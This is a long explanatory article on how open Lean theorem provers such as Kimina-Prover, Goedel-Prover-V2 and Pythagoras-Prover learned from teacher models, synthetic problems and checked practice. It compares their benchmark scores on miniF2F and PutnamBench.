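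This affected the proofs. One problem, from the 1983 AIME, is to find the logarithm of w to the base z, given its logarithms to the bases x, y and xyz. The model's proof is more than 100 lines long. At one point it states that log w = 24 log x, restates the same equation under a second name, proves that version and then uses it to prove the first. The mathematician Michael Stoll rewrote the proof in a fraction of the length, and another forum user pointed out that two tactics could replace most of what remained. Jia Li's explanation was that redundant steps make success more likely for a model that cannot check its steps in Lean, and that the reward depends only on success.

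The same reward also favours brute force. Mert Ünsal, another member of the team, described the model learning to prove that 69 is the smallest integer with some property by checking every integer up to 68. The method is valid, and may even be sensible when the bound is small, but little of it comes from Claude's explanations or the experts' proofs. The model seems to have learned it during practice, because proofs written this way passed the checker.

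### What came from outside

Kimina-Prover depended on more outside sources than the name of its main teacher suggests:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | Many of the Lean proofs behind the cold start |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning that connects informal and formal proofs |
| Kimi k1.5 | Informal mathematical reasoning, with reflection |
| Qwen2.5-72B | The base model, with its general knowledge |
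| QwQ-32B | Judgements of translated statements and ratings of difficulty |
| DeepSeek-Prover | Help in filtering out false statements |
| Gemini | Variants of training problems, for the small models of August 2025 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Prover served as filters that affected which problems the model practised on, whereas the model imitated the text from Claude, Kimi k1.5 and the annotators. A team with better annotators or more patience could perhaps have managed without the filters. Replacing Claude would have been harder, if the team's remark about the other models is right. People who know both mathematics and Lean could in principle have written the 20,000 reasoning traces, but writing out every step of their thinking alongside each Lean proof would have been slow.

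### The small students

In April 2025 the team released two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while the 72B preview was available only through a demonstration website. The team fine-tuned the small models on proofs written by the 72B model, which had itself learned from outside sources and its own checked attempts. The small models could learn from solutions to problems they would rarely have solved themselves, without going through the expensive reinforcement learning used to train the 72B model.

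The students also started with knowledge of their own. The 7B model's first working name indicates that it was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Liu had stressed that the 72B prover was less likely to have memorised solutions because it did not start from a mathematical version, but that argument doesn't apply to the 7B student.

On PutnamBench, one of the open models solved 10 problems with 192 attempts at each. The total was 192 because Ünsal, who had little compute left, ran 64 attempts and then another 128.

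The later generation of Kimina-Prover models is in the *Kimina Prover* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Numina publishes as AI-MO. Numina released a new 72-billion-parameter (72B) model on 10 July 2025, along with distilled 8B and 1.7B versions, and added a 0.6B version in August. The 1.7B model started from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and was trained on data from the new 72B model.

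In August, Numina also ran reinforcement learning on the two smallest models themselves. It used GRPO, corrected for a known bias that tends to make wrong answers longer. Numina left out problems that the model had solved more than half of the time, and had Gemini write variants of others. Unlike the preview's training, this run used Lean's error messages. In half of the training samples at each step, the model received a failed proof with its error message and had to repair it. The 1.7B model trained for 48 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which is within reach of a university group.

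### Scores from April to August 2025

All of these results are on the miniF2F test set:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 72B preview, April | 1 | 52.94% |
| 72B preview, April | 8 | 65.16% |
| 72B preview, April | 32 | 68.85% |
| 72B preview, April | 8,192 | 80.74% |
| 72B, July | 32 | 84.0% |
| 1.7B, distilled | 32 | 72.95% |
| 1.7B, distilled and reinforced | 32 | 76.23% |
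| 0.6B, distilled | 32 | 68.85% |
| 0.6B, distilled and reinforced | 32 | 71.30% |

The preview's best score is 197 problems out of 244, the first published result above 80% on this benchmark and ahead of general models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three months later, the new 72B model scored 84.0% with 32 attempts, according to its own page, AI-MO's *Kimina-Prover-72B*. The preview had scored lower with 8,192 attempts.

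The distilled 0.6B model has exactly the preview's score at 32 attempts, 168 problems out of 244, with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Its teacher was presumably the July model rather than the preview, so this isn't a case of a tiny student catching up with its own teacher. It does suggest that much of what the preview could do on this benchmark, with a modest number of attempts, fits into a model that runs on an ordinary laptop. (The comparison is slightly loose, because the team kept correcting faulty statements in the benchmark.)

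Numina's announcement reports 76.63% in one place and 76.23% in another for the 1.7B model trained with reinforcement learning, a difference of one problem. The model reaches 77.87% when it gets one chance to repair each failed proof, but this allows it up to 64 proofs per problem instead of 32.

### Training during the test

The July release's headline result, 92.2% on miniF2F (225 problems solved), came from what Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025), in *Kimina-Prover*, call test-time reinforcement learning search. This method continues training the model while it works on a particular hard problem, whereas ordinary sampling leaves the model unchanged however many attempts it makes.

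Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had made the idea prominent. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how AlphaProof generates millions of related variants for its hardest problems and learns from them. Some variants are easier than the original, so the model can prove a few of them. Lean confirms the proofs, and training on them makes the model better at that kind of problem and more likely to prove the original.

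Finding variants that help is the hard part. In April, Ünsal asked Lean users in Baksys's thread what questions a person would ask while working toward a difficult proof. He suggested proposing intermediate lemmas, trying special cases and relaxing the problem. A lemma may end up in the final proof, much like one of DeepSeek's subgoals. A special case usually won't, but working through it may reveal a method.

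Someone who downloads the 72B model and samples 32 proofs per problem can expect a score of roughly 84.0%. The 92.2% score includes extra learning directed at the problems under test, as did DeepSeek's 90.2% on the validation set. That extra learning may be worth the money for a user with one important theorem to prove. But the 92.2% measures the whole search system, so it is little evidence of what the small distilled models can do on their own.

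### Use outside the benchmark

Lean users tried the July models straight away. David Renshaw used the demonstration site to fill a `sorry` in Compfiles, a collection of formalised contest problems. In the *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (Bailey, 2025), a user reports that the 1.7B model kept looping even after it seemed to have found a solution, and that the 8B model sometimes did so too, on prompts as simple as proving that 2n + 1 is odd. Another user suspected the wording of the prompts, since these models can behave badly when a prompt differs from the training template.

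The 72B model also failed on a standard integral, the area under a semicircle of radius 2. Its reasoning reached the right substitution, x = 2 sin θ, on about the ninth page, but it never carried out the substitution in Lean and instead repeated itself for some 60 pages. On a second try it got further but still produced no complete proof. Another user then posted a proof by Claude Opus 4, which had tools for running Lean and searching Lean's library. The formal reasoning pattern was meant to connect informal ideas to Lean code, but here the model found the right substitution and could not turn it into code. One failure doesn't establish much, though integration is very different from the algebra and number theory that dominate miniF2F.

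The models are also tied to Lean 4.15, the version they were trained on. Baksys saw little loss of performance on somewhat newer versions of Lean's mathematical library, but names and tactics keep changing. In December 2025, Bailey, a team member, said there were no plans to make the existing releases support later versions.

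## How did Goedel-Prover-V2 learn from other provers' proofs and synthetic problems?

DeepSeek and Numina both relied on general-purpose models for part of their early training data. By the summer of 2025 there was a more direct way to get proofs, because DeepSeek had published its finished provers in April. Anyone with enough hardware could run them, keep the proofs that Lean accepted, and train a new model on those. A Princeton-led group did this to train Goedel-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It then trained both models further on synthetic problems near the limit of what they could prove.

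### The order of training

*Goedel-Prover-V2* describes three data sets, built one after another, and a final round of reinforcement learning:

1. The 7B and 671B versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote complete proofs, with reasoning. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two general models from Alibaba, on these proofs.
2. The new students and the 671B DeepSeek model wrote corrections of failed proofs. The group added the corrections to the first data set and fine-tuned again.
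3. The group generated synthetic problems around what the students could and couldn't prove, and continued the fine-tuning on the resulting data.
4. The students went through reinforcement learning, with Lean checking both fresh proofs and corrections.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each ended with model averaging, which blends a model's new parameters with older ones.

Running the 671B model to produce the corrections took 144 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas Numina had used eight for reinforcement learning on its 1.7B model. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the data sets or the students' scores after the first step, so it's unclear how much the students learned from DeepSeek's proofs alone.

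All of this needed formal statements to prove, and existing collections were poor. People checked a sample of the statements still unsolved and found that more than 80% mistranslated the original problem. The group therefore trained its own autoformaliser, starting from 50,000 translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

### New problems from failed proofs

When theorems were too hard for the student models to learn from, the group used scaffolded data synthesis, generating new problems around an existing one so that some were at a useful level of difficulty. According to the abstract of the *Goedel-Prover-V2* conference version, this began when progress on human-written problems levelled off.

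One method cuts new problems out of failed proofs. Suppose a student is working on the earlier theorem about positive numbers a and b with a + b = 1, and writes this:

```
  have h₁ : 0 < a * b := by
    exact mul_pos ha hb
  have h₂ : a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by
    have hb' : b = 1 - a := by linarith
    rw [hb']
    linarith
```

The last `linarith` fails, because the goal at that point is a(1 − a) ≤ 1/4, which isn't linear. The attempt as a whole is worthless as a proof. But Lean has a tactic called `extract_goal`, which prints whatever remains to be shown as a separate theorem, together with everything the proof may assume at that point. In this case the result would look roughly like this:

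```
theorem extracted (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hab : a + b = 1)
    (h₁ : 0 < a * b) (hb' : b = 1 - a) : a * (1 - a) ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  sorry
```

The student can now practise on the step it got wrong. Unlike DeepSeek's practice subgoals, these problems come from the student's own attempts and don't require a stronger model.

The drawback is that a failed proof may have gone wrong well before the point where Lean stopped. If the student had claimed that ab is at most 1/5, the extracted goal would be false and no amount of practice would prove it. So the group also adds the negation of each extracted statement, which asserts that the original doesn't always hold. A single counterexample then proves it:

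```
theorem bound_neg : ¬ ∀ (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hab : a + b = 1), a * b ≤ 1 / 5 := by
  intro h
  have h' := h (1 / 2) (1 / 2) (by norm_num) (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h'
```

This sets a and b to 1/2, which gives 1/4 ≤ 1/5, and the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` shows that this is false. Practice on such pairs should teach a model to identify false claims as well as prove true ones.

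The group also tried using `extract_goal` to repair proofs after training. The prover solves the extracted goal separately, and a script puts the solution back into the original proof. This raised the miniF2F score by one to two percentage points for the same budget.

### Easier and harder variants from Qwen3-32B

In the other method, Qwen3-32B first writes an informal solution to a problem in ordinary language. If the prover has failed on the problem, Qwen3-32B then writes simpler problems, each based on a core step of that solution. If the prover has succeeded, Qwen3-32B writes at least ten harder variants.

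The prompt for harder variants suggests several tricks, such as adding terms to an inequality or moving from real numbers to complex ones. Another is to disguise the problem by substitution. Suppose the original asks for a proof that some expression f(a, b, c) is never negative when a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. Putting a = 1/x, b = 1/y and c = 1/z turns the condition into

$$\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{z} = 1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad xy + yz + zx = xyz.$$

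The new problem is to show that f(1/x, 1/y, 1/z) is never negative under the second form of the condition. The mathematics is the same, but a prover now has to find the substitution before it can use what it has learned.

Many of the resulting problems are useless, so the pipeline filters them in several steps. The autoformaliser translates each problem twice. Qwen3-8B judges three times whether each translation matches the original, with the majority deciding, and the pipeline keeps at most one translation per problem. Qwen3-32B then judges four times whether the statement is true and whether it is too easy. To avoid losing hard problems, the filter removes a statement as too easy only if all four judgements agree. A majority decides whether the statement is true, and if it is judged false, the pipeline adds its negation to the data set. Some of these judgements will be wrong, which wastes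 training time or discards a good problem.

Qwen3-32B was also the starting point for the 32B prover, so the prover's synthetic problems came from a model of its own size. Many of its first proofs came from a model about twenty times larger. This is some evidence that writing useful practice problems doesn't take a much stronger model. It would be more convincing if the group had also trained a version without the synthetic problems, but the paper reports no such experiment.

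### Self-correction from Lean's error messages

The first Kimina-Prover's only feedback was whether a proof had passed. Goedel-Prover-V2 can also use Lean's error messages to revise a rejected proof, working from both the messages and its earlier attempt. It could do this twice in the main tests.

Reinforcement learning trained the model to write proofs and to correct them at the same time. Half of the inputs asked for a complete proof, and the other half gave the model a failed proof and asked for one correction. The model made eight attempts at each input, and training used only inputs where between one and six attempts succeeded. The group had also explored reinforcement learning over several rounds of correction, but considered its attempts immature. Self-correction benefited more than ordinary proving. Pass@32 with correction was still rising at the end of training, after the score without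 correction had levelled off. The group attributes this to the earlier fine-tuning having few good examples of corrected proofs.

To find out which parts of the feedback matter, the group extended the model's context to 128,000 tokens and allowed up to five revisions per attempt. It then compared three versions on miniF2F:

- With the full feedback, the model averaged 92.7% with 32 attempts per problem.
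- Without the error messages, it did significantly worse, although it could still see its failed proof.
- Without the reasoning from its earlier attempts, it did slightly worse.

So the model does seem to make use of what Lean reports, beyond the bare fact that the proof failed.

The 92.7% is slightly above the 92.2% that the same model reaches with 8,192 attempts and no corrections, and it requires far fewer proofs, since 32 attempts with five revisions each produce at most 192. The reduction is smaller in the standard setting with two revisions, which uses up to 96 proofs per problem and scores 90.4%, compared with 90.5% for 128 independent proofs.

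Correction can also keep a model working from a flawed plan. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Goedel-Prover-V2 tries a 1966 Putnam problem about listing the positive integers that aren't squares. The revised proof relies on the same mistaken chain of lemmas as the first, while fresh attempts on the same compute budget led to a valid proof. Error messages are good at exposing a misused tactic or a wrong type, but are less helpful if the plan itself is wrong.

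### Model averaging

Late in training, the students' pass@1 rose while their pass@32 fell. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 10% chance of proving each of two theorems on any one try. After more training, it proves the first theorem 60% of the time and never proves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 30%, but its pass@32 has dropped from about 97% to 50%. The model uses one approach more reliably and no longer uses others. The drop in pass@32 matters more than the gain in pass@1 because a prover usually gets many tries.

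The group's answer was to mix the fine-tuned model with the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

θ₀ and θ are the parameters of the base model and the fine-tuned model, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, a parameter that training moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends up at 0.28. The calculation is simple and needs no further training.

The paper defines α in two opposite ways. In the formula, α is the weight of the fine-tuned model. In the description of the experiments, which tried values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the paper calls it the weight of the base model. But the same passage then equates a lower α with a larger share of the base model, which agrees with the formula. The second definition is therefore probably a mistake, and the averaged models in the experiments contain 10% to 40% of the base model rather than 60% to 90%.

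Increasing the base model's share of the mixture lowered pass@1. Pass@32 was highest at an intermediate share, and the improvement was larger when the model could correct its proofs.

### Scores

On the miniF2F test set, both students overtook both of their DeepSeek teachers:

| Model | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 75.6% | | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
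| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| The same, with self-correction | 86.7% | 89.3% | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| The same, with self-correction | 90.4% | 92.6% | |

With 32 attempts per problem, the 8B model solves about five more of the 244 problems than the 671B model. A student model can outperform its teacher partly because it trains only on the teacher's successful proofs and then trains further on its own attempts.

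The difference is larger on PutnamBench, where the 32B model solved 43 problems with 32 attempts each and DeepSeek's 671B model solved 22. Self-correction raised the 32B model's total to 57. With self-correction and 184 attempts per problem, it solved 86, while DeepSeek's model solved 47 with 1,024 attempts. The total of 86 was the best result by an open model at the time, but it is only about 13% of the 644 problems in the version the group used.

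Other published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the comparison with DeepSeek. The paper's introduction lists 44 solved PutnamBench problems, while its results table lists 43. The download page, Goedel-LM's *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*, predates the paper and gives the 8B model 83.0% on miniF2F instead of 84.6%.

### Was Qwen3-8B already a student?

The 8B prover may have learned from larger models before it saw any of DeepSeek's proofs. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Qwen3-8B among the models that Alibaba distilled from larger ones. Alibaba first trained the small model on finished answers from larger models. The small model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B. This second phase gave much denser feedback than Lean's verdict, because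 the teacher supplied a target for every token.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B through its longer sequence of stages, which included reinforcement learning, and it isn't on the list of distilled models. QwQ-32B, a separate model, generated candidate solutions for the first stage.

The paper names Qwen3-8B as the starting model for the 8B prover, but Goedel-LM lists Qwen3-8B-Base, the version from before the distillation. The paper is probably right, since it is later and more detailed. If so, the smallest Goedel prover got some of its general reasoning, through the distillation, from models of up to 235 billion parameters, and its first Lean proofs from models of up to 671 billion.

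### Pythagoras-Prover

In June 2026 a group led from Imperial College London and the University of Edinburgh did to Goedel-Prover-V2 what its makers had done to DeepSeek's prover. The new models, Pythagoras-Prover, have 4 and 32 billion parameters and started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. (Qwen3-4B is another of Alibaba's distilled models.)

Goedel-Prover-V2-32B wrote the training proofs. Goedel's autoformaliser first translated 852,641 problems into Lean from collections of ordinary mathematics problems. The prover attempted each one twice, and Lean accepted a proof for 28% of them. Leang and colleagues sorted the errors in the rest into seven types, such as failed tactics and references to theorems that don't exist. Two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, then wrote 331,069 simpler problems based on the failed steps, and 79% of these yielded a valid proof. Variants of hard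 contest problems added 338,683 proofs, bringing the total to more than 800,000.

The students trained on easy problems first and hard ones last. Each example had to fit into 8,192 tokens, so when the reasoning and proof together were too long, the group kept only the proof. Leang and colleagues write that this worked better than training on the full text, but in their table the 4B model scores 79.1% with the rule and 80.7% without it.

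The last stage of training needed no outside prover. A newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, rewrote each theorem in five ways, for example by generalising it or turning one step into a separate problem. Each Pythagoras model then wrote one proof for each of its new theorems and trained on those proofs. The group had found that training the 4B model on the 32B model's proofs was unstable. They did not check the new proofs in Lean, because checking about two million of them would have required too many resources. In a random sample of 2,000, 87.8% were valid.

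So roughly one in eight of these proofs was wrong, but the models still improved. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, the 4B model rose from 79.1% after the first fine-tuning to 86.1%, and the 32B model rose from 84.0% to 89.8%. A round of reinforcement learning came in between, but Leang and colleagues describe its effect as modest. With 2,048 attempts, the 32B model reached 93.0%. However, each model lost a few points on MiniF2F-ALF, the group's set of altered miniF2F problems.

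On PutnamBench, Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 problems with 32 attempts, fewer than the 57 that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with self-correction. With 2,048 attempts it solved 93. To compare the cost of fresh attempts and corrections, Leang and colleagues count how many earlier tokens a model has to look back at while writing. If it reads m tokens and writes a tokens, the count is

$$ma + \frac{a(a+1)}{2},$$

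because every new token looks back at the whole input and at everything written so far. By this measure, 1,024 fresh attempts by Pythagoras-Prover cost about 5% less than 184 attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2 with two corrections each, and they solved 88 problems against 86.

The choice of measure matters a great deal here because this one heavily penalises long inputs. By the group's own averages, the fresh attempts generate about 19 million tokens per problem and the corrected ones about 12 million. Pythagoras-Prover also had 672 problems to choose from, while Goedel-Prover-V2 had 644. The results suggest that the two approaches are about equally good at this budget, as a difference of two problems is too small to show that either is better.

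### The family tree

The line of descent now runs through five sets of models, with the main contribution of each to the next:

```
DeepSeek-V3 (671B)
   |   plans for proofs
DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B and 7B)
   |   proofs and corrections
Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B and 8B)
   |   proofs by the 32B model
Pythagoras-Prover (32B and 4B)
   |   the 4B model itself, as a starting point
Gobble-Prover-4B
```

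The largest model writing proofs for the next generation shrank from 671 billion parameters to 32 billion, while scores rose. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, the best models of the three successive generations scored 82.4%, 88.1% and 89.8%. A team could train a strong small prover in 2026 without running a 671B model, but it would still benefit from one indirectly, because Goedel-Prover-V2-32B learned to write Lean from DeepSeek's proofs. The diagram omits the Qwen models, which supplied the starting parameters for both the Goedel and the Pythagoras provers, and many of the practice problems.

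Gobble-Prover, from October 2026, has a narrower purpose. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) deals with problems where a user has several possible answers and doesn't know which is right. Trying to prove a separate statement for each answer multiplies the work, so Gobble-Prover handles them in one joint proof. Its makers fine-tuned it on only 5,000 examples, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. They made a 1.7B version in the same way from one of Numina's distilled Kimina models, and trained both with Lean 4.26, eleven releases after the version Numina's models were trained on.

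## How much of the skill comes from the teacher and how much from checked practice?

From DeepSeek-V3 to Pythagoras-Prover, scores rose while the teachers got smaller, so copying alone can't explain the students' skill. The clearest test of the teacher's contribution would be to train the same prover with and without the teacher's data. Ren and colleagues don't report such an experiment, and *Goedel-Prover-V2* gives no scores for its students after training on only DeepSeek's proofs. The indirect evidence suggests that a teacher matters most early on, when its data introduces kinds of proof that a small model would almost never write by chance, and that practice with Lean then helps the model write them more reliably.

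### How a student can beat its teacher

Lean filters the teacher's output. Suppose a teacher proves a certain theorem on one try in 20. The chance that it produces at least one valid proof in 32 tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

The developers keep only the valid proofs. With 1,000 theorems of this difficulty, 32,000 attempts would give about 1,600 valid proofs, covering about 806 of the theorems. A student that learned to reproduce those proofs would solve 81% of the list on its first try, against 5% for the teacher. Memorising a list has little value, but the gain carries over to new theorems to the extent that the student learns methods rather than particular proofs. Without a checker, the student would see 19 bad proofs for every good one and learn to imitate the bad ones too.

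Filtering can't add proofs that the teacher never produces. If the teacher succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 32 tries yield a proof only about 3% of the time. The training set therefore favors theorems that the teacher proves fairly often, and a student that only imitated the teacher would prove those more reliably but would prove few harder ones. To prove harder theorems, the student needs another source of proofs, such as a second teacher or its own practice.

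Goedel-Prover-V2-8B learned from a second teacher and from its own checked practice, and it scored 2.2 points higher than the 671B DeepSeek model on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. Both scores vary by about 0.6 points between runs, so luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the lead. Some of the lead may come from the 8B model's base, Qwen3-8B, which differs from both of DeepSeek's base models.

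### What the small students did not inherit

The other two families allow a more direct comparison, because each has a small model that learned from a large one. Ren and colleagues give scores for both pairs, with the DeepSeek models in reasoning mode:

| Test and models | Attempts per problem | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, Kimina (7B, 72B) | 1 | 52.5% | 52.94% |
| | 32 | 63.1% | 68.85% |
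| | 1,024 | 70.8% | 77.87% |
| miniF2F, DeepSeek (7B, 671B) | 1 | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| | 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| | 1,024 | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| | 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet, DeepSeek | 1,024 | 29.6% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek | 32 | 9 problems | 22 problems |
| | 1,024 | 11 problems | 49 problems |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek | 512 | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The 7B Kimina model matches its teacher on a single attempt but is seven points behind with 1,024 attempts. The gap between Ren and colleagues' own two models is 3.3 points with one attempt and between 6.7 and 6.9 points at every larger number of attempts. They describe the gap as widening considerably between 1 and 8,192 attempts, but all of the widening happens by 32. Their 7B model needs 8,192 attempts to reach 82.0%, about what their 671B model reaches with 32.

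Two models can have similar pass@1 scores but differ over many attempts, because hard problems contribute almost nothing to pass@1. Suppose the large model proves some theorem once in 500 tries and the small one proves it once in 20,000. Both almost always fail on a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the large model has an 87% chance of finding a proof and the small one has a 5% chance. The small students seem to have learned the proofs their teachers write routinely, but fewer of the ones their teachers find occasionally.

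The PutnamBench results fit this explanation. With 1,024 attempts per problem instead of 32, the 671B DeepSeek model solves 27 more problems and the 7B model solves two more. Extra attempts don't make up for a near-zero chance of success on each one.

The small model also benefits less from reasoning before it writes a proof, which is the part of its skill that goes back to DeepSeek-V3. With 8,192 attempts on miniF2F, reasoning adds 10.6 points to the large model's score and 7.0 to the small one's. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts, reasoning roughly triples the large model's total but lowers the small model's from 23 to 11. (Reinforcement learning also shaped both models' reasoning.)

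The 23 is also odd because it includes 13 problems that the 671B model never solved. Ren and colleagues traced these to the 7B model's frequent use of two library facts about the sizes of finite sets, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which don't appear in the large model's proofs. They present this as a skill that the small model discovered through reinforcement learning. If they are right, it is a good example of practice producing something that the teacher didn't have. But two of the 7B model's Putnam proofs are already known to be invalid, so some of the 13 solutions may turn out to be invalid when checked.

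### What each stage of training added

Reinforcement learning is the easiest stage to isolate, because developers often publish scores from just before and just after it. On miniF2F:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 7B | 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| STP, 7B | 32 | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Kimina-Prover, 0.6B | 32 | 68.85% | 71.30% |
| Kimina-Prover, 1.7B | 32 | 72.95% | 76.63% |

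The two Kimina gains are 2.45 and 3.68 points, according to model pages from Featherless AI, a hosting company (*AI-MO/Kimina-Prover-RL-0.6B* and *AI-MO/Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B*, 2025). These gains equal six and nine problems out of 244. The first 72B Kimina-Prover gained more, rising from 61.8% to about 69%. DeepSeek has not published a score for its 7B model after distillation and before reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much practice contributed there.

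The STP result comes from *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, in which Kim and Yun (2026) tried to get more training signal from each failed proof. They reward single tactics as well as whole proofs, using Lean's error report. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score better than the faulty tactic and everything after it, because the later steps build on a broken one. They add each tactic's score to the training signal at its first token. With 64 attempts, the score on miniF2F rose by 2.5 points, while on ProofNet it went from 19.1% to 19.0%. Richer feedback helped a little, at least for a 7B model on these two benchmarks.

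Reinforcement learning had only a modest effect on Pythagoras-Prover. Leang and colleagues take this as a sign that their training data was good, since the model had already learned from valid proofs in order of difficulty and had little left to gain. They also mention another possible explanation, that a pass-or-fail reward gives weak guidance about the many valid proofs that look unlike what the model usually writes.

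Much of the checked practice happens before reinforcement learning, in expert iteration, which developers count as supervised fine-tuning, so the few points gained from reinforcement learning understate the effect of practice. The clearest case is STP, a prover that invents conjectures to practise on. In Kim and Yun's tests with 32 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scores 46.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that adds STP's self-play scores 54.9%, a gain of 8.7 points. Kim and Yun's own reinforcement learning then adds 1.4 points, bringing the score to 56.3%.

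Similarly, the 4B Pythagoras-Prover model gained seven points after its first fine-tuning, mostly by training on its own proofs. We can't conclude that practice supplied a twelfth of the skill, because nobody has reported how the base model would have scored without any Lean training, and the last problems on a benchmark are usually the hardest to solve.

### Why practice needs something to start from

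A small amount of mathematics helps to explain why most developers start with a teacher's proofs. Language models write one token at a time, and training changes how likely each token is. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, show that reinforcement learning with a correct-or-incorrect reward pushes token j up or down in proportion to

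$$P_j\,(s_j - \bar{s}).$$

Here P_j is the probability the student currently gives the token, s_j is its chance of eventually succeeding if it picks that token, and s̄ is its average chance over all tokens. (The formula leaves out some refinements of the training algorithm.) The push is upwards for tokens that lead to success more often than average. But the push is proportional to P_j, so a token the student almost never picks gets almost no push, however useful it would be.

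Suppose a library theorem would make a proof easy, but the student writes its name with probability only 0.001. The student succeeds 80% of the time after writing the name and 10% of the time on average. One round of practice then gives an expected push toward the name of 0.001 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.0007. Ordinary supervised training on a teacher's finished proof containing the name gives a push proportional to 1 minus the name's current probability, which is 0.999. At first, then, one written example has more effect than a thousand rounds of practice. Once the name is reasonably likely, practice takes over and can teach the student where the theorem works.

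The same limit applies to on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token. Alibaba used this method in the later phase of Qwen3-8B's training. The formula is the same, except that the teacher's preference for a token replaces the token's chance of success. Armandpour and colleagues conclude that the teacher can strengthen what the student is already somewhat likely to write, but can do little to introduce something new in a single step.

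They also measured when the teacher's guidance helps. For two small Qwen3 models answering questions from BoolQ and MMLU, they sampled tens of thousands of continuations per question to estimate which tokens lead to correct answers, then compared the teacher's guidance with that estimate. The two agreed more on answers that were going wrong than on answers that were going right. On the latter, many of the differences between teacher and student were only stylistic, such as "four" versus "4". Agreement was weak overall, and neither benchmark involves proofs, but the result is consistent with Goedel-Prover-V2's use of its 671B teacher to correct failed proofs.

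### Provers with little or no help from a frontier model

If teachers mainly save time, a prover trained without one should still learn to prove some theorems. Four systems come close to having had no teacher, though each had some outside help.

STP generates many of its own problems and proofs. It reaches 67.6% on miniF2F with 25,600 attempts per problem and solves eight PutnamBench problems with 3,200 attempts per problem. But the training that produced the 8.7-point gain above started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and some of that model's training data included explanations written by a much larger DeepSeek model.

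BFS-Prover looks like stronger evidence for practice. It writes proofs one tactic at a time, runs each tactic in Lean, and extends the most promising partial proof. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists the original 7B version at 72.95% on miniF2F, and BFS-Prover-V2 at 82.4% for the 7B model and 86.1% for the 32B model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner raises the 32B score to 95.1%. These provers started from Qwen2.5 models. The developers haven't released the training data, so outsiders can't check who wrote the proofs in it or whether it overlaps with the benchmark.

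AlphaProof learned largely from its own checked proofs, but Leang and colleagues say it used Gemini to write a proof for each variant problem before the variant could enter the training set. AlphaProof is therefore better evidence of what practice can do with enormous resources than of what it can do without a frontier model.

NanoProof, from October 2026, comes closest to a prover without a teacher. Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, trained it from scratch in three stages:

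1. It read 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code.
2. It learned from about 258,000 proof steps taken from Mathlib, Lean's human-written mathematical library.
3. It practised on 96,967 statements from Numina's public collection, which a language model had translated into Lean.

A single network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic, and the search drops the invalid ones. When a tactic splits a goal in two, the search works on each part separately, so progress on one isn't lost when the other fails. A program removes redundant steps from successful proofs before they go into the training data. In one run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

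After 45 hours of practice on eight GPUs, NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test set, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 512 search steps in each. Numina's distilled 0.6B model scores 68.85% with 32 attempts. Kripner and Straka say NanoProof isn't strong enough for olympiad or Putnam problems.

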